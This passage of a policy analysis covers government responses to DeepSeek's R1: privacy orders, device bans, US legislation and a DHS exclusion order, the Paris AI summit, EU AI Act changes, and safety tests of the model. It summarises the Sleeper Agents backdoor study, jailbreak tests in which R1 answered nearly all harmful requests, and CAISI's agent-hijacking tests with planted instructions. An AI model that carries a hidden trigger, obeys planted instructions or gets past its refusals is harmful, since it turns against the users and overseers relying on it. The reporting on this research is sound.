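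DeepSeek's Chinese origin only partly explains these cases. In March 2023 the Garante issued the same kind of order against OpenAI, which switched off ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks while it added privacy notices and age checks. The EU's highest court had also twice struck down agreements on data transfers to the United States, partly because of American surveillance. DeepSeek's location weakened its legal position, but OpenAI had to follow the same rules that regulators believed DeepSeek had broken.

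In June 2025, Italy's competition authority opened an investigation into whether DeepSeek warned users clearly enough that its chatbot could make up facts. It closed the case after DeepSeek promised better warnings. The case concerned a fault in the model itself, but every chatbot has this fault, and any developer could give such warnings. It was about consumer protection and had little to do with catastrophic misuse.

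### Bans on government devices

On 24 January 2025, three days before the stock market fell, the US Navy told personnel not to use DeepSeek for work or personal tasks, citing security and ethical concerns about the model's origin and use. The Pentagon's Defense Information Systems Agency began blocking access on 28 January, according to NDTV Profit's *US Bars China's DeepSeek From Federal Contracts, Orders Removal From Agency Systems*.

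FedScoop's *Federal workers rarely seek DeepSeek, but it's happened* describes how other agencies acted on their own. The Agriculture Department blocked DeepSeek on 28 January with a Microsoft security tool that blocked other public AI sites based on their risk scores. By June, the department had counted one attempt to reach DeepSeek. The Transportation Department followed on 30 January but at first had trouble finding all the web addresses to block. White House staff also asked agencies informally whether anyone was using DeepSeek, and a former official said that nothing significant came of it. The bans placed very little burden on the agencies and probably did not prevent much use.

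On 31 January Texas became the first US state to ban DeepSeek from state devices. Governor Greg Abbott's ban also covered the Chinese social media apps RedNote and Lemon8 and several share-trading apps. Most of the apps on his list were unrelated to advanced AI. He said Texas would not let the Chinese Communist Party infiltrate its infrastructure through apps that harvest data. On 10 February New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, banned downloads of the DeepSeek app on state-managed devices and networks, citing surveillance, censorship and the theft of technological secrets.

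Australia issued Direction 001-2025 on 4 February under its Protective Security Policy Framework, the security rules that bind federal departments. The direction required departments to remove DeepSeek's products, applications and web services from their systems and prevent new installations. The head of the Home Affairs department cited the amount of data DeepSeek collected and the chance that a foreign government could demand it. The minister, Tony Burke, described the approach as "country-agnostic", although the direction named only DeepSeek. Private citizens could still use the app.

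South Korea's foreign, trade and defence ministries blocked DeepSeek on their computers in February 2025, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). DeepSeek suspended new downloads in the country from 15 February on the advice of the national privacy regulator, which later found that the company had sent users' data abroad without consent. Downloads resumed in late April, after DeepSeek revised its privacy terms.

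On 9 July 2025, the Czech cybersecurity agency issued a formal warning under the country's Cyber Security Act about DeepSeek's apps, websites and APIs, and the government banned them from the state administration. The agency cited weak data protection, the collection of data that could identify users, and China's legal and political system. It addressed the risk of data transfers more precisely than most, because it exempted DeepSeek's open models if experts could inspect the code and users ran them locally without contact with DeepSeek's servers.

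### DeepSeek in Congress

In early February 2025, Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat from New Jersey, and Darin LaHood, a Republican from Illinois, introduced the No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act. They modelled it on the 2022 law that removed TikTok from federal devices. They cited a finding by the security company Feroot that DeepSeek's login page contained code that could send user information to China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms company barred from operating in the United States. Researchers saw no such transfer in their North American tests but could not rule one out for other users.

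Members of both parties introduced a broader bill, the No Adversarial AI Act, on 25 June 2025. FedScoop reports that it would ban DeepSeek on government devices and create a register of AI systems from foreign adversaries, with a procedure for removing systems from the register. The bill would extend a ban on one company into a general rule based on country of origin, but would place no new duties on American developers.

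Congress instead used the annual defence authorisation act, which became law in December 2025. *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, as the provision is titled in AGORA, an archive of AI laws, gave the Pentagon 30 days to require the removal of "any artificial intelligence" developed by DeepSeek or its parent, High Flyer. The ban also covers AI from companies that High Flyer funds or in which it holds at least 20 percent, and it applies to contractors when they work on Pentagon contracts. Because it covers any AI that DeepSeek developed, it includes model weights on a computer with no internet connection. The defence secretary can grant waivers for purposes such as research or security testing.

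AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604*, a separate provision on intelligence agencies, is much narrower and covers only the DeepSeek application and any successor application or service. It omits the model weights, which the act's Pentagon provision covers, even though intelligence agencies presumably have more secrets to protect. The most likely explanation is that different committees wrote the two provisions, since section 6604 closely resembles the device bill.

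Section 1532 is less strict on other Chinese developers. It only requires the defence secretary to consider guidance against those he judges a risk, although the law firm Freshfields' *AI Supply Chain and Security* (2026) counts them as covered by the ban too. Freshfields also notes that the act orders security standards for AI that the Pentagon buys, and a committee to study the path towards artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most tasks. Those provisions are closer to a response to AI risk in general, but they concern the Pentagon's own suppliers and planning.

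### The Homeland Security order

The widest American ban came eighteen months after R1. Markwayne Mullin, the secretary of homeland security, signed Exclusion and Removal Order 2026-01 on 24 July 2026, though CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* dates his letter to 26 June. His department released the order on 19 October and published it the next day in the Federal Register, the government's official journal.

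Mullin acted under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Congress passed that law after the government removed the Russian company Kaspersky's antivirus software from its computers. An interagency council investigates a supplier and privately recommends action. The supplier then has 30 days to respond and can challenge a resulting order in a federal appeals court, according to Mondaq's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion And Removal Order Against Acronis AG*. That first order, in September 2025, targeted a Swiss company, Acronis, so officials have not used the law only against China.

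The order bars civilian agencies from buying anything from DeepSeek or its affiliates. It also requires them to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems, along with third-party products "developed using DeepSeek implementations". That phrase clearly covers an assistant that runs on R1's weights in an American data centre. It might also cover a model distilled from R1, or even software that a programmer wrote with DeepSeek's help, so contractors have good reason to want a clearer definition.

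Contractors have to check for such products in what they supply to civilian agencies and in what they use to do the work. They have three business days to report any they find, according to the law firm Wiley in Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026). The duty also applies to subcontractors. A company that has built DeepSeek into its internal tools may therefore have to separate those tools from its government work.

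Private companies and individuals can otherwise keep using DeepSeek. The order does not require companies to disclose their use of Chinese models, though a separate proposal would. It also does not cover national security systems. The Department of War (the Pentagon) and the director of national intelligence issued parallel orders for those systems. Those two orders give no reasons and do not cover products built on DeepSeek's models, according to Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026).

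Agencies can ask for an exception if they need a product for a critical function or can show a national interest. ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026) reports that they had to apply within 60 days of the order's issue, which would have put the deadline on 22 September, four weeks before the public could read the order. CyberScoop instead describes the 60 days as advance notice. The secretary must review the ban every year.

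### The evidence in the order

Mullin wrote that DeepSeek's models present "multiple threat vectors". Most of his reasons concern the hosted service. DeepSeek's servers are in China, where the government has wide powers over private companies' systems. The service collects users' personal information when they sign up and may track their devices. Prompts from federal employees or contractors could reveal sensitive matters, and Chinese analysts could combine them with public data to learn about American people or programmes.

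IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026) reports that the department also cited public research that had found critical vulnerabilities in DeepSeek's iPhone app. The security company NowSecure had described such flaws in February 2025, including that the app sent some data unencrypted. These flaws were concrete, but they were in one app and DeepSeek could fix them.

The case against the models themselves is weaker. The department warned that they may contain malware or other vulnerabilities. R1's weights come in a file format designed not to run code, so ordinary malware would have to be in the accompanying software, which experts can inspect. Harmful behaviour trained into the weights would be much harder to find. For the 2024 paper *Sleeper Agents*, researchers at Anthropic and other institutions trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as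 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. The experiment shows that a developer could hide a back door in open weights, but it is not evidence that DeepSeek did.

MeriTalk's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products* adds that the department warned of inaccurate, biased or harmful output. This ground comes closest to treating R1 as a signal of risk from AI generally, since American models can produce such output too. CyberScoop notes that some of the privacy concerns could also apply to American models. The order nevertheless responds to these shared problems by excluding one Chinese supplier.

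### China's reply

Chinese officials responded on 20 October. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that China opposed "overstretching" national security and would protect its companies' rights, according to Boston 25 News. The commerce ministry called the restrictions discriminatory and demanded that Washington revoke them. It also said that the order disregarded what Trump and Xi had agreed, and urged the United States to use the two countries' new AI dialogue, according to The Korea Times' *China says US' DeepSeek ban disregards Xi-Trump consensus*.

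The complaint about discrimination has some basis, since American services also collect prompts. But China's security ministry has raised similar security concerns about American AI. According to TechRadar's *The great AI Irony*, it has warned people who use American models through unofficial resellers about weak encryption, retained data and possible back doors for spies.

### A real data risk and a broad remedy

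Governments have good reason to keep official data off DeepSeek's hosted app, because a rival state can search it. They control their own devices, other chatbots are easy to get, and the bans leave the public free to use the app. An agency does not need proof of spying to change supplier.

It works less well for downloaded weights, which the measures treat in quite different ways.

| Date | Measure | Legal basis | Weights run locally |
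|---|---|---|---|
| 30 January 2025 | Italian order | GDPR | Not covered |
| 4 February 2025 | Australian direction | Federal security framework | Possibly covered, as "products" |
| 10 February 2025 | New York ban | Governor's control of state devices | Not covered |
| 27 June 2025 | Berlin referral | Digital Services Act and GDPR | Not covered |
| 9 July 2025 | Czech warning | Cyber Security Act | Exempt, on conditions |
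| December 2025 | US defence act, section 1532 | Act of Congress | Covered |
| December 2025 | US defence act, section 6604 | Act of Congress | Not mentioned |
| 24 July 2026 | Homeland Security order | Supply-chain act of 2018 | Covered |

If an agency ran R1 on an isolated computer, its prompts would not reach China. The American measures that cover this use must therefore be based on concerns about hidden back doors or biased answers, or on distrust of the supplier. Back doors are a fair reason for caution in sensitive systems, because testers can't prove that a model has none. A hostile state also has a stronger motive to plant one than a company that depends on American contracts. Still, the Czech exemption shows that a security agency could take the data risk seriously without treating every copy of the model as if it sent data to China.

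The stated reasons also don't fully explain why the Homeland Security order names only DeepSeek. Other Chinese developers run hosted services, and in September 2026 American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of copying American models on an industrial scale. One innocent explanation is that the 2018 law works through investigations of particular suppliers, which take time, and DeepSeek was the most famous Chinese developer.

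Commercial motives may have mattered too. Nine days before Mullin signed, Albergotti (2026) wrote in *Washington confronts China's open-source models* that officials might declare Chinese models a supply-chain risk, and that citing national security was one way to make American companies stop using them. In his view, distillation was what really angered American laboratories. Gonzalez (2026), in *Washington bans DeepSeek from government agencies*, also connected the ban with competition and with accusations of distillation. But officials did little to hurt DeepSeek's business outside government, and they had shelved a plan to put the company on the Entity List, so a wish to protect American companies can't be the whole explanation.

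The bans bind government staff, contractors and one Chinese developer. They do not change the rules for American developers. Separately, in September 2026, the General Services Administration, which buys for many federal agencies, issued a contract clause for language models that handle government data. Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) explains that suppliers must report security incidents and changes to their models, and must check the subcontractors that handle the data. The clause applies to all suppliers, whatever the developer's nationality, which suits a data risk better than a ban on one developer. It does not address whether the models can help someone build a weapon.

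## The European Union, Britain and the Paris summit

European regulators acted against DeepSeek's app because of how the company handled data. Political leaders were more interested in what R1 implied about competition. Some found it encouraging, reasoning that if a little-known Chinese company could match OpenAI on a much smaller budget, a French or German one might too. They could make this argument at the AI Action Summit, which France and India hosted in Paris on 10–11 February 2025, two weeks after the market fall.

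### An agenda older than R1

Britain had held the first summit in the series at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, warned that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. The Paris organisers gave safety much less attention. They chose five themes (the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance) and included safety under trust.

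R1 did not cause this change. President Emmanuel Macron's envoy, Anne Bouverot, told French legislators on 5 February that he had decided to hold the summit more than a year earlier (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 31*, 2025). She wanted to show practical uses of AI in fields such as health and industry, and to raise the international profile of France and Europe in AI. Delegates also had information about the dangers. The governments at Bletchley had commissioned a scientific review of AI risks from a panel led by the Canadian researcher Yoshua Bengio, and the panel published it on 29 January, while R1 was still in the headlines.

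### The speeches

Macron closed the first day with a speech aimed largely at investors. In *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle* (Macron, 2025), he announced €109 billion of private investment in France and said this was on the same scale as recent American announcements, allowing for the size of the two countries. He presumably meant Stargate's $500 billion, which is a similar sum per head, since the United States has about five times as many people as France.

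Most of the speech was about speed. Macron complained that Europe was usually too slow, and promised to simplify its rules and to build data centres the way France had rebuilt Notre-Dame, with a fixed deadline and one person in charge. He called the summit "a wake-up call for our European strategy", two weeks after Trump had used the same phrase about DeepSeek. He also promised to protect copyright and children, but did not discuss dangerous capabilities and left regulation to the following day. The German broadcaster DW reported that in his closing address on 11 February he again favoured cutting red tape, but said trustworthy AI needed regulation.

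JD Vance, the American vice president, was blunter. "I'm not here, this morning, to talk about AI safety," Vance (2025) said in his *Remarks*, adding that he had come to talk about opportunity. He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and complained about the EU's privacy law and its Digital Services Act. In the full speech, posted by the GitHub user lmmx (2025) as *Transcript of JD Vance remarks at Paris AI Summit*, he also argued that established companies often want safety rules because they keep out competitors. That can happen, but a month later OpenAI, one of the most established AI companies, asked Washington for relief from state rules. Near the end, Vance acknowledged that some safety concerns remained valid.

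Vance warned at length about one danger, dependence on authoritarian states. "From CCTV to 5G equipment, we're all familiar with cheap tech," he said, as quoted by CBS News, adding that such technology was heavily subsidised. He argued that buying it let a hostile government into a country's information infrastructure. Sanger (2025) noted in *Vice Presidential Pool Reports of February 11, 2025* that Vance issued several warnings to China without naming it. His argument is stronger for telecoms equipment, which the manufacturer has to maintain and update, than for downloaded model weights.

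Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, gave safety more attention than the other two did. In her *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*, she defended the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, as a single set of safety rules for 450 million people. She said that safety was in the interest of business, then promised to cut red tape. She also mentioned that some people expected models to approach human reasoning within a year, but instead of urging caution, she said that Europe needed to "act and accelerate".

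None of the three named DeepSeek in these speeches, so the speeches are poor evidence of R1's influence. Diplomacy may explain some of the silence, since China's vice premier was also at the summit (Adamson and Madhani, 2025, *JD Vance says AI is 'on par with the invention of the steam engine'*) and Macron said he wanted to work with Chinese companies. DFRLab's *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025) concluded that EU leaders had replaced safety with competition as their main focus. That is a fair description of Macron's speech to investors but slightly unfair to von der Leyen, who promised to make the rules easier to follow but did not offer to drop them.

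### Two refusals to sign

About 60 governments, including China's, endorsed the summit's closing statement, the Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025). It commits them in general terms to AI that is open, inclusive, safe and sustainable. The signatories praised the work at Bletchley and at a second summit in Seoul, but placed no new duties on developers of frontier models.

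The United States and Britain declined to sign the declaration, apparently for opposite reasons, the Law Gazette observed. Washington gave no reason, though Vance's speech left little doubt about its views on international rules. The British government said it agreed with much of the text but found it unclear on global governance and too weak on the "harder questions around national security", according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found it hard to tell what the government disagreed with. A spokesperson for the prime minister denied that Britain was following the American lead, BusinessCloud reported.

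Britain said it refused to sign the summit statement because the statement did too little about risk. One reason to doubt this explanation is that a government with that complaint could have signed and then published its reservations. Neither Britain nor the United States, which also refused to sign, cited DeepSeek.

Some people outside industry also supported a retreat from the Bletchley agenda. In *Expert Comment*, Tasioulas, Cofone and Green of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI welcomed the shift away from the earlier summits' emphasis on AI safety, although they thought the Paris summit was a missed chance to agree on global governance.

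### A chance for latecomers

The French hearing on 5 February shows how European officials understood R1 more clearly than the speeches do. Bouverot told the legislators that DeepSeek had shown that open source was a cheaper and more agile route for newcomers, and that the French developers Mistral and Kyutai had already taken it. She disliked that DeepSeek could give slanted answers to political questions, so she wanted French and European alternatives that respected European values.

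Others at the hearing were warier. Sophia Chikirou, of the left-wing party La France Insoumise, asked why France had not blocked DeepSeek, as Italy had. Julien Nocetti, an adviser at the foreign ministry speaking in a personal capacity, had China's military uses of AI in mind when he warned that states can exploit open source for strategic ends. Benoît Tabaka of Google France doubted DeepSeek's low cost figures. These objections are reasonable, but they would not apply to an equally capable open model from Paris.

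European companies welcomed R1 too. When Mistral released a new open-weight model on 30 January, it praised DeepSeek's recent releases and offered its own model as a base for building reasoning models. Hemanth Mandapati, who ran the German start-up Novo AI, told Reuters that switching from OpenAI's model to DeepSeek's had taken minutes. Mistral could learn from a competitor's published work. Novo AI got a cheaper supplier, but its switch did not make Europe less dependent on foreign models.

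Mistral soon produced evidence that supported the optimists. In June 2025 it released Magistral, its first reasoning model, trained with a modified version of the group-comparison method used for R1. The larger version scored 73.6 percent on the 2024 AIME, against R1's 79.8 percent. A European company with a fraction of OpenAI's money had come close to R1 within five months. The result would also have interested anyone who saw R1 as a sign of risk, because other groups could adapt the method too.

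### InvestAI and the AI Continent Action Plan

Von der Leyen's main announcement in Paris was InvestAI, a plan to mobilise €200 billion. A group of investors and companies had pledged €150 billion, and she added €50 billion. According to the European Commission's *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (2025), the total included a €20 billion fund for "gigafactories", which are very large computing centres for training advanced models. Start-ups and researchers could share these centres.

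She justified the plan by arguing that developers should compete on how innovative they are and "not just on their access to chips or the size of their financial firepower", an argument that fits R1 well. The day before, in her *Speech by President von der Leyen at the European working meeting*, she had promised that the gigafactories would stop computing power from becoming "a monopoly of a few". She also insisted that the race was far from over.

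The remedy follows less obviously from DeepSeek's example. The Commission planned for each gigafactory to hold about 100,000 advanced chips. DeepSeek says it trained V3 on 2,048, so one gigafactory would have nearly 50 times as many. If R1 showed that clever engineering can make up for a shortage of chips, it weakened the case for spending billions on them. Defenders of the plan could answer that the final training run was only part of DeepSeek's spending, but that would make R1 a less hopeful precedent for companies without much money. Mistral itself raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, most of it from the Dutch company ASML, which makes chipmaking machines.

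The Commission was already moving towards InvestAI before R1. It had begun its smaller "AI factories" programme in 2024, and in July of that year von der Leyen had proposed a European AI laboratory modelled on CERN, the particle physics centre near Geneva. The Commission's Competitiveness Compass, an economic strategy published on 29 January 2025, already included the gigafactories. It came out two days after R1 set off a fall in technology shares, too soon to have been drafted in response. R1 and Stargate probably made it easier to raise the money and announce the larger sum.

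The Commission turned these promises into the AI Continent Action Plan on 9 April 2025. Under the plan, the Commission aimed to set up at least 13 AI factories and up to five gigafactories, and to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years. Only 13.5 percent of EU companies were using AI, so the plan also covered training and help with adoption. Businesses would get a help desk for the AI Act, and the Commission would ask them where the law was causing uncertainty.

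The emphasis on adoption has some outside support. In *What Would a 'Sputnik Moment' for US–China AI Competition Look Like?*, published by the London defence think tank RUSI, Huw Roberts argued that R1 was not a turning point, partly because Western companies could copy its methods and run them on more chips. He thought China might pull ahead more quietly, by using cheap models better across its economy. On that view, Europe could gain more from using AI well than from building the largest models.

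### Deregulation and its earlier origins

On the day of Vance's speech, the Commission adopted a work programme that listed the AI Liability Directive for withdrawal. It had proposed the directive in 2022 to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue. The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused a system's harmful output. Claimants would not then have needed to explain the inner workings of a system that even its developers might not fully understand.

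The Commission said it withdrew the directive because it saw no prospect of agreement. Governments and the European Parliament had made little progress on the proposal in more than two years, and in 2024 the EU had updated its older law on defective products to cover software. Axel Voss, the German conservative in charge of the directive in the Parliament, blamed lobbying by the technology industry. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told the Financial Times that the EU was cutting rules to make itself more competitive, not because of American pressure. Neither Voss nor Virkkunen mentioned R1 in their explanations.

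Much of this programme originated with Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank. In a September 2024 report, four months before R1, he argued that Europe was falling behind in technology partly because of complicated and overlapping rules, including those on AI and data. A year later he proposed pausing the AI Act's next stage, the rules on high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring. More than 40 European companies, including Mistral and ASML, had already asked in July 2025 for a two-year pause that would also have covered general-purpose models.

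The Commission at first refused any pause. But in November 2025 it proposed delaying the AI Act's high-risk rules, because the technical standards that companies needed for compliance were late and many member states had not yet appointed authorities to enforce the rules. The bodies writing the standards had missed their original deadline of April 2025. The Commission was also under American pressure. The Trump administration had lobbied against the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models in April, and an EU official told the Financial Times shortly before the proposal that Brussels had been discussing changes to the AI Act with Washington. The National Law Review reported that the delay took effect on 27 July 2026, just before the first high-risk rules were due to apply.

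| Part of the AI Act | Original start | Current start |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain uses, such as social scoring | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

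The Commission did not cite DeepSeek as a reason for the delay. Competition with China may still have influenced the people who asked for it, though a general fear of falling behind is hard to trace to one model. Draghi's report, the late standards and American lobbying are enough to explain the loosening without R1.

### The rules on general-purpose models

The delayed rules govern particular uses of AI. The EU kept to its schedule for the rules on general-purpose models, which come closest to addressing the dangers of R1. Since August 2025, developers of new general-purpose models sold or released in the EU have had to publish a summary of their training data and adopt a policy on copyright. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them for dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine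 developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers of the riskiest models can comply with the Act. It covers help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation and loss of human control over AI. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed it, while Meta refused. The Act's duties for these models apply to any developer that puts one on the European market, so the EU had binding rules on dangers that most American responses to R1 did not address. But legislators had agreed the Act in 2024, so the rules, like Trump's repeal of Biden's order, were not a response to R1.

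R1 also exposed a weakness in them. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. Training a language model takes roughly six operations for each active parameter and each token, so for V3

$$C \approx 6ND = 6 \times (3.7 \times 10^{10}) \times (1.48 \times 10^{13}) \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters active for each token and $D$ is the number of training tokens. This is about a third of the threshold. Judging by DeepSeek's cost figures, R1's additional training added only about 5 percent. A model that matched o1 in mathematics would therefore have escaped the automatic presumption, and with it the testing duties, unless the Commission designated it on other grounds, such as its capabilities or number of users. As an open model released before August 2025, R1 also had a lighter set of duties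 and until August 2027 to meet them.

The Commission can change the threshold, but kept it at $10^{25}$ in its July 2025 guidelines. Lowering it after R1 would have been a clear example of a government treating the model as a sign of risk and tightening the rules for everyone, including Mistral.

### Britain

Britain committed to faster AI development a week before R1's release. Matt Clifford, a technology investor, wrote the AI Opportunities Action Plan for the government, which published it on 13 January 2025 and backed all 50 of his recommendations. The government promised to increase publicly owned computing power twentyfold by 2030 and to create "growth zones" where data centres would get planning permission faster. Clifford also recommended continued support for the AI Safety Institute, which Britain had founded in 2023 to test advanced models.

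Peter Kyle, Britain's technology secretary, responded cautiously to DeepSeek's sudden popularity. In late January he said people would have to make their own choices about the app because the government had not had time to understand it fully, and he warned that the model had censorship built in. The warning was about DeepSeek as a Chinese product, but he left open the possibility of other concerns.

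Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models, but the government has not introduced the bill. In February 2025 the Guardian reported that ministers were delaying it to stay in step with the Trump administration and avoid making Britain less attractive to AI companies. These reported reasons suggest that ministers were responding to Washington rather than to DeepSeek.

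On 14 February, three days after the summit, Kyle renamed the institute the AI Security Institute. He said it would focus on the most serious risks, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on bias or freedom of speech. A new team would work with the Home Office to study criminal misuse of AI. The announcement did not mention DeepSeek. On the same day, the government signed a partnership with Anthropic to promote the use of AI in public services.

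Critics saw the new name as a concession to Vance, which is plausible given the wording and how soon it followed his speech. But the institute's work changed less than the new name suggests, because it had tested from the start whether models could help with weapons and cyberattacks. The narrower remit suits open-weight models like R1 because it includes criminal misuse. The institute needed companies' cooperation to examine closed models before release, but it could download R1 without permission.

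## Safety tests of R1 and how governments used them

Anyone could download R1 and test how dangerous it was, and a few companies did so within days. The American government published its first results at the end of September 2025, after DeepSeek had released two newer models.

### Warnings in the first weeks

The International AI Safety Report, a review for the governments that attended the Bletchley summit, came out nine days after R1. Yoshua Bengio led a team of 96 experts on it, according to Mila's *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025). They had finished writing in December, so they could not assess R1. Bengio's late note on new developments was about OpenAI's o3. He thought its early results in programming and scientific reasoning called for urgent safety research, according to Research Money's *AI systems are getting better as autonomous AI agents* (2025).

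Some of the review's general warnings still applied to R1, including those about open weights and about competition that leads developers to spend less on managing risk. Bengio told the Guardian that week that R1 meant a closer race, and that closer races are usually bad for safety. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 47* focused more on the open weights. Google had closed accounts linked to misuse of its Gemini models, but nobody could cut off people running downloaded copies of R1.

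On 31 January, researchers at Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania published a test of whether R1 would refuse harmful requests. They took 50 requests at random from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful prompts on subjects such as cybercrime and misinformation, and used an automated method to get past the model's defences. R1 complied with all 50. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B complied with 96%, OpenAI's GPT-4o with 86%, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro with 64%, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 36% and the preview version of OpenAI's o1 with 26%.

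A model that complies with 94 percent of harmful requests would still comply with all 50 in the test about 5 percent of the time, so the test can't separate R1 from Llama. The gap between R1 and o1 is much too large to be luck. Cisco, which sells AI security products, suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods might have weakened the model's safety. Llama's result counts against that explanation, since Llama did almost as badly and Meta had spent far more on training. Governments worried about weak refusals in open models could have cited Llama, an American model, from the same results.

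Amodei gave a more alarming account of R1 in his February interview with ChinaTalk. Anthropic regularly tests whether models will produce information about biological weapons that is hard to find with a search engine or in a textbook. He said DeepSeek's model had done worse than any other Anthropic had tested, with no blocks at all against producing this information. He did not think the model was dangerous yet, but he thought models might become so before long. He urged DeepSeek's engineers to take the problem seriously.

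Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, and outsiders can't check the comparison because Anthropic has not published the questions or the scores. But Anthropic had the same worry about its own model. In May 2025 it put stricter protections on Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would help someone with basic technical training make such a weapon.

DeepSeek published its own safety assessment in September 2025, with the peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper in Nature. The January version had none. Its researchers used public and in-house tests, in many languages, and tried to get past the model's refusals. They rated the safety of R1 alone as moderate, about the same as the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and as much better when combined with DeepSeek's "risk control system", separate software that screens conversations. DeepSeek can run that software on its own service,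 but people who download the weights get the model without it and have to build any filter themselves.

### From AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to develop tests and guidance for advanced AI. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let it examine their models before and after release. When Lutnick renamed the institute CAISI on 3 June 2025, he complained that people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security", and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators.

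Much of the technical work continued after the change. CAISI still makes voluntary agreements with developers and tests whether models can help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. But Lutnick told it to resist "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology. Its other tasks include comparing American AI with that of adversaries, tracking the adoption of foreign systems, and looking for security flaws and "malign foreign influence" in them, according to *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published by its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The AI Action Plan then gave CAISI the job of testing Chinese models for political content and publishing the results where appropriate.

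CAISI dealt with American developers more quietly. In September 2025 OpenAI announced that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which an attacker could have combined to take over a user's session. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. CAISI had no similar arrangement for reporting flaws privately to DeepSeek, so a public warning was a reasonable way to reach people who used its models. But readers of the government's own publications mostly saw the faults of Chinese models.

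### The evaluation of September 2025

CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek on 30 September 2025. It tested three DeepSeek models (the original R1, an update called R1-0528 and the newer V3.1) against OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. The 19 benchmarks covered ability, cost, security and political content. The best American model beat V3.1, the best of DeepSeek's three, on almost every measure of ability. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking tasks and small in mathematics, as Cybernews' *DeepSeek popularity raises concerns* noted.

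One group of tests concerned agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in something an AI agent reads, such as an email. According to CAISI, an agent that obeys may send the attacker its user's private data or download malware. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents built on American frontier models. In the simulated office, attackers got V3.1 to send phishing emails in 48 percent of attempts and GPT-5 in none.

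CAISI also sent the models openly malicious requests, using a common technique for getting past refusals. R1-0528 answered 94 percent of them, while the American reference models answered 8 percent. The American models repeated few misleading Communist Party narratives, and the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many. V3.1 repeated them in 5 percent of its English answers and 12 percent of its Chinese ones, compared with 2 to 3 percent for the American models, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study*.

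Lutnick concluded that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind", and that the results showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted".

The choice of comparison models makes the American lead in ability look larger than it would in a comparison of open models. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, nearly seven months after R1, and the test did not include o1, which R1 had matched. The fairest American counterpart to DeepSeek's models is gpt-oss, whose weights are also public. CAISI reprinted eight of its ability scores in December, and V3.1 beat gpt-oss on six and lost only on the two hacking benchmarks. So DeepSeek was well behind the best closed American models but slightly ahead of OpenAI's open one.

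The claim that DeepSeek cost more to use rests on a single comparison, in which GPT-5-mini was 35 percent cheaper on average than V3.1. CAISI chose GPT-5-mini because the two models performed about equally well, which is a sensible way to compare value. But the following spring, CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro and found it cheaper than its American counterpart on five of seven benchmarks.

For the safety tests, CAISI ran DeepSeek's downloaded weights on its own machines, so the results had nothing to do with Chinese servers. This was the right test for a business that planned to run the model itself. But it left out DeepSeek's risk control system, so the 94 percent figure does not describe what a user of DeepSeek's website would have experienced. The missing filters are still unlikely to account for the whole gap, given how poorly R1 had done in the Cisco test.

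Lutnick's statement about "foreign AI" goes beyond the evidence, because every foreign model in the evaluation came from DeepSeek. CAISI did not test Mistral's models, for example. It also did not show that DeepSeek's nationality had caused its models' weak refusals.

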